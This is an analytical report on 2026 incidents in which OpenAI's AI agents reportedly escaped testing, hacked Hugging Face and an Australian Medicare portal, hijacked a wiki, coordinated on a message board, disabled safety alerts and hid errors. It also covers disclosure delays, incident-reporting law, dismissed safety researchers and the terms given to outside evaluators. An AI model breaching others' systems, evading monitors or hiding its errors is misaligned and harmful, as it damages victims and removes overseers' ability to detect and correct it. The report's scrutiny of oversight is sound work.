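Only the Hugging Face and Medicare rows have enough dates to calculate the lag between the company's discovery and public disclosure, and the Medicare figure is approximate. In the other five cases, it is unknown when the company found out. The rows for Meta and Google contain too little information to show whether either company is more or less open than OpenAI.

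Anthropic's row is easy to misjudge against the others. Anthropic made its announcement without a victim or a journalist forcing it to, which compares well with OpenAI's silence about the wiki. But anything its models did in April was at least 91 days old by then, about as old as the Medicare intrusion was when it became public. The announcement also came nine days after OpenAI's about Hugging Face. Without the date on which Anthropic found out, it is unclear whether it searched its records because of that news and reported what it found straight away, or had known for months and found it easier to admit once a competitor had admitted something worse.

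### When should the clock start?

The Medicare case best illustrates how much the delay before the public learns of an incident depends on the date it is counted from. OpenAI's agents got into the portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this sometime in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The New York Times covered the story on 23 September.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Intrusion to discovery | 44–74 |
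| Discovery to notice to the government | 10–40 |
| Notice to the New York Times report | 13 |

OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion 84 days after it happened, but possibly only ten days after discovering it in August. A critic can cite the first figure and a defender the second. The 84 days include weeks when OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion. Those weeks are evidence of poor monitoring, but OpenAI couldn't have concealed an intrusion it hadn't noticed, so a charge of concealment has to start from the discovery.

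The Australian government learned of the incident somewhere between 10 and 40 days after the discovery, and where the delay falls in that range matters. A careful company might need roughly ten days to work out what its agents had touched and whom to call, but it is hard to explain forty days that way when a government's health system is involved. The Australian public waited somewhere between 23 and 53 days after the discovery, although for the last 13 of them its government also knew and could have told them.

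Counting the delay from discovery, however, favours companies that don't monitor their agents. Such a company would learn of an intrusion only when a victim reported it. If it issued a statement the next day, its disclosure lag would be one day, however long the intrusion had gone on. A company that searched its old logs and found an incident from the spring would look much worse if the delay were counted from the incident, though it had behaved better. Companies should therefore give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that readers can judge their monitoring and candour separately.

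The date of discovery can also be defined in several ways. An engineer may notice odd activity on Monday, a colleague may trace it to an agent on Thursday, and lawyers may agree the following week that it counts as an incident. A company that wants to report a short lag between discovery and disclosure will be tempted to use the last date.

### Did OpenAI speak only because Hugging Face had?

In their October commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) accused OpenAI of disclosing the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced it. They have a stake in the subject, since they say they have worked inside a frontier laboratory and help AI whistleblowers.

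Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July saying that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It didn't know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's version of the days in between. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity inside the company, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of the credentials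 from its own investigation. OpenAI made its announcement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

If this is accurate, OpenAI couldn't have disclosed the intrusion before Hugging Face did, because it didn't yet know about it. Once it knew, it took one day to disclose, which is very fast. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, is about right if one counts from the intrusion, but the headline could suggest that OpenAI withheld the news for ten days.

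The inquiry of 17 July is the best evidence for OpenAI's account. A company that knew it was the attacker would have taken a considerable risk by asking the victim about the damage, because the question would look terrible if the truth came out. Hugging Face could also contradict OpenAI if it had never received that message or the one on 20 July.

But nobody outside OpenAI has verified when it found out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI commissioned a separate review from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, and asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period ended three days before Hugging Face's notice, so the reviewers were not asked to check the date of discovery.

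By 26 May, models that OpenAI was testing had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. That was 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Jackson and Ford add that the team also saw an agent using a message board. OpenAI says it learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it told the public within a day. But the public heard nothing about agents getting out of their test environment until that announcement, eight weeks after some of OpenAI's staff knew.

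California has since sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" for weeks, and it treats the claim that the company became aware of the attack only after Hugging Face spoke as proof of alarming gaps in its monitoring. This is a charge of negligence, which fits badly with the suspicion that OpenAI knew about the attack and kept quiet. Evidence that OpenAI did not know would strengthen California's argument.

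Turner, Scorah and Koch have a stronger case about the German-language wiki. They cite Reuters for the claim that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. They also quote a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents. If OpenAI did know for weeks, it withheld the information, and it didn't have to wait for a victim to act before disclosing it. The evidence so far doesn't show suppression, because nobody has described an attempt to stop the wiki's users or the investigators from talking. Altman responded to complaints about the delay by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," which acknowledges the delay but doesn't explain it.

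The dates don't show whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack on Hugging Face if Hugging Face hadn't already publicized it. Its silence about the wiki hijacking, which had no comparable publicity, makes it more plausible that OpenAI would have said nothing. But hijacking a wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers, and a small incident is easier to leave out.

### Two employees' warnings

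Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the attack that something like it might happen. According to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, they wrote in emails that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The reporters had seen the messages.

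OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to a machine-written summary on the Straits Times page. According to the same summary, outside researchers found several security flaws at OpenAI, and the company at first dismissed their reports.

Emails written before an event are better evidence than what people remember afterward, and OpenAI has since conceded much of their substance. NPR reported that after the attack, the company admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. But a large company receives many warnings, and newspapers hear about the ones that come true. Judging how reckless the executives were would require knowing how many equally worried emails they had received about dangers that never appeared.

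The events in the Times account amount to a management failure. The two employees complained inside the company, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone ordered them not to speak outside it. Few companies publish their staff's complaints, so the privacy of these complaints until late September is weak evidence of concealment.

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If executives approved such a statement after reading in emails that the oversight was inadequate, they misled the public about the risk. A court would have to compare the dates of the emails and the assurances, and check whether the same people saw both.

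### What OpenAI published

OpenAI disclosed little in the first weeks. Three days after its announcement, executives at other AI companies were demanding details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions at a round table, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, the victim, was more forthcoming. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected parts of it on 30 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI's update on 29 July consisted of seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

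On 5 August OpenAI presented some findings at a security conference, where it first revealed the agents' message board. Its full 37-page report came out on 26 August, together with 91 pages from METR and Redwood.

OpenAI's report included some facts that were damaging to the company. OpenAI said that a team had noticed the agents' internet access in May, and it conceded that with hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It also described what the agents did inside its own network on 19 July. Those actions hadn't contributed to the attack, and no outsider would have known about them.

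In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI, unlike METR, had quoted almost nothing of what its models wrote while reasoning. Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI had included nothing of what its employees were thinking, an omission that matters more for the question of who knew what. OpenAI reported that a team saw the agents online in May, but did not say whether that team told anybody senior or why the tests went on. OpenAI also identified one affected company only as "Organization 1", though that company may have preferred not to be named.

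In September OpenAI began regularly reporting misbehaviour by its models. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the first batch described six incidents. These included AI systems that hid errors, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). In October OpenAI added a case in which an agent disabled automatic alerts, TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) reported.

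The disclosure of the October case is better evidence of openness than the Hugging Face reports. After July, OpenAI could hardly avoid publishing something about an attack that its victim had already described in detail. The October case happened among agents working inside OpenAI, so no outside victim could reveal it. The finding was also embarrassing, because companies depend on such alerts to know what their agents are doing.

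The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which incidents to include. It began less than two weeks after Reuters exposed the wiki case, so press attention may have hurried it along. The scheme has also hurt OpenAI, because California drew on the company's own disclosures when it prepared its lawsuit. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed that an unpublished incident is harder to sue over. If disclosure stays voluntary, the companies that disclose most will give their opponents the most material, while quieter companies with the same problems escape attention.

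### What the law required

Incident-reporting laws could remove that disadvantage, because every company would have to report. In 2026, however, these laws covered few incidents of this kind, and the reports went to officials.

| Rules | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State officials; a yearly anonymous summary for the public from 2027 |
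| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

SB 53, the main American law in force at the time, requires a company to report to California when it loses control of a frontier model and someone dies or is injured, or when one of the law's catastrophic risks occurs. None of the seven cases is known to have physically hurt anyone or come near the law's threshold for a catastrophe. An agent could therefore break into a health insurance portal without the company having to report it.

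Another part of the law comes closer to applying. It requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that hacking was to be expected because its agents were taking a hacking test. California could answer that the test was designed to measure attacks on practice targets, not to find out whether agents would evade OpenAI itself. The agent that disabled alerts may be a clearer example. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported either incident, because the reports are confidential.

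California's lawyers seem to have found other laws more useful. On the first page of their complaint, they cite the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, which are much older than SB 53 and were not written for AI.

In Europe, the duties apply to models on the EU market. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI may therefore have been required to report to the AI Office within five days of learning that Sol was involved.

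Data breach laws don't fill the gap either, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify people, and in these cases that organisation was the victim. A victim that hasn't noticed the intrusion can't warn anyone until the AI company tells it.

If the 15-day rule had applied in the Medicare case, OpenAI's 10 September notice to Australia would have been on time only if the company had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. Under a 72-hour rule, the notice would have been late for any discovery date in August. Each of these deadlines runs from discovery, so a company that monitors poorly gets extra time.

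### The case for narrow duties

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) contains the companies' main argument against broader reporting duties. It is dated 12 May, two weeks before OpenAI's team saw agents on the internet. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

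The Forum wants the law to define a reportable incident precisely and tie it to particular harms or thresholds. It argues that officials will miss serious incidents if a broad definition brings in too many reports, and that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, so their numbers won't be comparable. It wants near misses and early warnings to go through voluntary channels instead. Its members have shared such information with one another since signing an agreement in March 2025, and the Forum says this has led to concrete security improvements. It worries that companies would share less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. It also thinks deadlines shouldn't assume that a company already knows the cause, because rushed reports are unreliable.

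The 2026 cases support the point about comparing numbers, since the companies and their accusers use "incident" for anything from an agent hiding an error to a break-in lasting days. The point about deadlines is weaker than it seems. Hugging Face issued a short notice on 16 July that admitted what it didn't yet know, published a full reconstruction 11 days later, and then corrected the reconstruction. The first notice didn't need to explain the cause to be useful. A law could likewise ask for a brief alert within days and an analysis later, and the Forum's own wording allows this.

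The most doubtful part of the Forum's approach is its treatment of early warnings, such as the May observation at OpenAI. Under that approach, OpenAI could have chosen to share the observation with other companies, but no official would have had a right to hear of it. An official who received it might not have understood it or acted on it, and might have had hundreds of other warnings to review. But the people who did receive it worked for OpenAI, which was trying to release its models on time, and the tests continued.

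### What inquiries had found by December

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, served a subpoena later that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, but no court has ruled on his allegations.

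Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed or outside researchers had found. If the figure is right, it is the clearest evidence of withholding in any of the 2026 cases, because OpenAI evidently had a count and gave it to investigators without publishing it.

The figure of 80 calls for caution, because it comes from OpenAI's opponent in a lawsuit and because "lost control" could cover both an agent that strayed briefly within OpenAI's own network and one that broke into a hospital's. Inc. Russia, summarising the complaint, reports that OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems, in some cases reaching employees' personal data, and that most of these incidents had not been public. Many of the 80 therefore probably involved outside organisations.

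If OpenAI notified the victims, it did the most urgent thing, because they could then change their passwords and repair their systems. Some may have asked for silence while they did so. Security researchers likewise tend to tell the people who can fix a software flaw before they tell the public. But this only justifies withholding names and technical details, and OpenAI could have published the total without identifying anyone. Customers, lawmakers and other companies would then have known in the summer that the Hugging Face incident wasn't an isolated accident.

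Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstruction. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the state complains that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Companies often dispute how much a subpoena covers, and a thin first response may be an opening position. It could also mean that the full list of incidents is worse than what is public. A judge could read the subpoenas and replies and decide whether OpenAI had been reasonable, but outsiders have only the state's description.

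OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the published reports, stronger safeguards and the new reporting scheme as signs of "an extensive and transparent effort". He didn't dispute the figure of 80 in the statement. He is right that other companies have had similar problems, and they have received less scrutiny, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI told the public about fewer incidents than it told the state.

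A coalition of 15 states has demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The office writes that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, but OpenAI says it used the model only for internal research.

The review by METR and Redwood remains the most detailed outside account, though it covers only one week of one incident. OpenAI has since dismissed an employee who had been a contact for one of the evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November, days after California sued, OpenAI announced agreements giving METR and three other organisations deeper access to its models and records. California may learn more through its lawsuit, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over its list of incidents with the date it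 discovered each one.

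## Dismissed safety staff, outside evaluators and whistleblower law, 2024 to 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they acted within the company's norms, and Korbak and Balesni believe OpenAI dismissed them for pressing it on safety.

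Dismissing an employee does more to silence the colleagues who remain than the person dismissed, since a former employee with a grievance has good reason to talk to the press.

### From a safety proposal to a leak inquiry

The Wall Street Journal published the fullest account, which Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper on reading the reasoning steps that a model writes out before it answers. They argued that developers should preserve this ability to see how agents make decisions. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

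In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs for AI models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

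Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face review, for which METR hired him to help read the agents' logs. Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak says he had warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to be sure outsiders couldn't view OpenAI's intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, managers called them to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

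### What each of them was told

OpenAI gave none of the three a written explanation, so the reasons in this table are the ones they remember hearing.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and disappearing messages | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
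| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it |

Korbak's public account has become more specific. In a post on 8 October, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI had given him no details of what he had said or done, and no other reasons. Later that month he and Balesni told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. Both statements can be true if "the way I communicated" referred to the app. But someone who read only the post would think OpenAI had punished him for talking to METR at all, which would be much worse.

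The popular summary, as in The Hans India's headline *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, doesn't fit Wang's case. According to the Journal, only "some" of the three had turned on disappearing messages, and the reason Wang remembers for her firing has nothing to do with Signal. Financial Express reported that she wrote that the executive's inbox was mixed in with hers on her phone, and that she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it must object to something else Wang did, which it hasn't specified.

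### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's answer

The three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. They denied being the source for The Information's article or dealing with outsiders beyond their mandate, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time".

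They made three recommendations, none about their own jobs: that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking to safety experts elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

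OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed that keeping models monitorable needed an industry-wide commitment, and said it would have news within weeks about contracts with outside assessors.

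OpenAI also claimed to have found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It thus implied that the researchers had done something worse than they admitted, but gave no details that readers could check. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. That policy is normal and can protect a former employee as well as the company, but these three researchers had already discussed their dismissals in public.

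### What remains unproven

OpenAI's version has some support. There had apparently been a leak, and a company investigating one has reason to worry about self-deleting messages, especially if they went to the man it suspected, because it can't check afterwards what they contained. Greenblatt has denied giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

OpenAI had also tolerated a good deal of public criticism from these researchers. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and was glad he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while working there, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Wang had signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, as had 1,385 other people by her count. If OpenAI had been set on punishing people for their opinions, it could have acted earlier and against far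 more of them.

However, all three had been arguing for measures that would disadvantage OpenAI in some way. An industry-wide ban on less readable designs could mean giving up a more powerful model, and Korbak wanted outsiders to see more of the company's secrets. In a post quoted by Scripps News, Balesni said they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He was less certain after the Journal's report, saying part of him hoped it had just been a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

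The best evidence would come from the other people OpenAI questioned. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the rule was probably a pretext. If OpenAI dismissed everyone who had broken it, whatever their views on safety, the researchers' suspicion would look much weaker. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had told staff in writing not to use Signal with METR. Its spokeswoman said the app "wasn't approved", which could mean the company had banned it or nobody had thought about it. An independent lawyer could read the investigation file and answer these questions without publishing secrets.

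The dismissals can lead to self-censorship even if they were justified. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His report is second-hand, and he has an interest in the matter, but the fear would be reasonable. An employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs over something involving outside safety groups can't tell which contacts are still safe, and the simplest precaution is to avoid them all. She also knows that security staff may ask to see her phone, where they might find messages to a lawyer or regulator. A precise explanation from OpenAI would at least reassure employees who hadn't done what the three were dismissed for.

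On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI asking it to explain why it had dismissed the three, whom they called "apparent whistleblowers" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They gave the company until 13 November to say what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter is not legally binding, unlike a court order or a committee subpoena.

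### Aschenbrenner and other cases

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff for alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was on a team working on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on that team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. He said he had shared it with board members after a serious security incident, and that doing so had annoyed the company's leaders. He said the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was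 the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

Aschenbrenner's case resembles Balesni's, because both men say they sent outsiders a cleaned-up safety document. But Aschenbrenner could name the document, so the public argument was about whether its contents were secret. In 2026 OpenAI didn't identify any document. Izmailov's dismissal counts slightly in OpenAI's favour, since he isn't known to have made a similar complaint to the board.

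In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the executive who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic material for adults. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The dispute is about how she treated a colleague, so the known facts of the leak cases don't help resolve it.

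The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support group, has collected 22 cases from the industry, naming the people in 6 and keeping the other 16 anonymous. Some people may only be willing to talk anonymously, but readers can't check their stories, and AIWI didn't ask the companies to corroborate them. A support group is also much more likely to hear from people who feel wronged than from people who raised a concern and saw it fixed. The collection can therefore show what retaliation looks like to employees, but not how often people who raise concerns suffer it.

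A better estimate would compare everyone who raised a safety concern at a company in a given year with colleagues in similar jobs, looking at how many in each group left and why. Companies with formal reporting channels have some of the records needed, but none is known to have published such a comparison.

### Who lets the evaluators in

Outside evaluators could reduce the need for whistleblowers, because an employee wouldn't have to risk her career to reveal something an independent expert had already seen. That depends on what the company lets the expert see and publish. In the United States, evaluators generally have no legal right to enter a developer's offices or use its unreleased models, so they have to negotiate for access.

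Companies usually have final say over what outside evaluators publish about their models. In late 2025, Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded terms that let evaluators publish independently after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their text. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments play a "critical role" in safety. Seven months later, METR (2026) tested the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers did not know whether OpenAI had used its power to restrict the text.

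The Hugging Face review had better terms, which the published report describes in detail. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned for two days but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own investigation of the incident. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its experiments.

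OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the scope and terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, and this statement is useful because METR could have refused to make it.

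METR depends on good relations with companies, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside evaluators. They wrote in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting and redacting, though they stood by their conclusions. This is close to self-censorship, and few organisations would admit to it. It also suggests that the right to publish isn't enough to make an evaluator independent if the company can decline to invite it again.

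### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence".

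In negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two unnamed people told Reuters, whose report The Indian Express published as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Reuters also saw an existing contract that let a company block the publication of confidential information. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and only redacted confidential information.

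By 15 October Anthropic had largely kept its promise to one evaluator, METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have more limited arrangements. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

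OpenAI revealed a week later that it had run a pilot before Altman's pledge. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood examined its system for monitoring agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't say independently what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, so the terms were worse in this respect than those of the Hugging Face review.

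OpenAI's new agreements, dated 16 November, are with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the main arrangements of 2026.

| Evaluation | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model and its full reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood, Hugging Face (July–August) | Six days on site, over 1,000 transcripts | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could say whether anything important was missing |
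| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring (July–August) | Code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Broad summary only, with redactions that evaluators couldn't disclose independently |
| METR at Anthropic (October) | Nearly that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but not customer data, legal material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI (November) | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and researchers | OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

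Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that OpenAI hadn't met Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR, which had proposed a much broader survey, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the question raised by the two employees' emails about poor monitoring.

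So far, he is right about the pledge. An employee can ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last week, whereas these evaluators have an agreed list of topics. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says they fulfil its commitments under a White House accord signed on 29 September. That may be true, but Altman promised more on 12 September. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he asked why the company was still bargaining with auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised so much, and that nobody had a good answer.

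One of Apollo's terms is particularly important for whistleblowers. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, and a careful investigator would want a second source anyway. But if an employee describes a conversation that left no record, OpenAI can keep that account out of the report by refusing to confirm it. Wang has said she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

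### The case for keeping secrets

Some limits on evaluators are meant to protect trade secrets rather than hide danger. Developing a frontier model is very expensive, but a rival might need only a short description of a training method to copy it. An evaluator who works at OpenAI and then at Anthropic would still know what she saw at OpenAI. The companies have therefore discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, and having employees watch them as they work.

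Security is a stronger reason, because a leak may harm people outside the company. If METR had published the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring before the company fixed them, an attacker could have used them, and a future AI agent might have learned of them from its training data. Evaluators are also attractive targets because they may hold several companies' secrets. Attackers stole a key METR used to access publicly available models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems. METR, which disclosed both incidents itself, believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

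Researchers also need to trust one another. An engineer who expects her half-formed worries to appear in the newspaper may stop writing them down, and then managers and auditors won't find them. OpenAI made a version of this argument when it said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". But staff may also stop writing things down if they think the company could later treat a safety discussion as a breach.

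A model's architecture, its internal design, is the hardest material to classify because competitors would like to have it, but it can also determine whether a model writes its reasoning in words that people can read. Anthropic gives METR generous access but excludes architecture, and OpenAI's leak inquiry was also about architecture. A partial solution is to keep the design secret but publish its effect on safety. OpenAI did some of this when it reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

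### An engineer with no crime to report

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco finds that her company's planned design for its next model will make most of the model's reasoning unreadable. She fears that its agents could then prepare an attack on other companies without anyone noticing. Her managers listen, disagree and go ahead. No statute requires a model's reasoning to be readable, so the danger she could report involves no obvious crime.

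Most existing American law gives little help to an employee who wants to report that her company cannot read everything its AI agents are thinking. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. Federal protections mostly cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud and workplace safety. She would be in a stronger position if the company had told investors that it could read everything, because she could then report a false statement. Whistleblowers took a similar route in 2024 when they complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the wording of OpenAI's contracts.

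California's SB 53 goes further, and has protected some employees since January 2026 even if the company has broken no law. The engineer would have to meet several conditions:

- Her job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A colleague in sales who overheard the same discussion wouldn't qualify.
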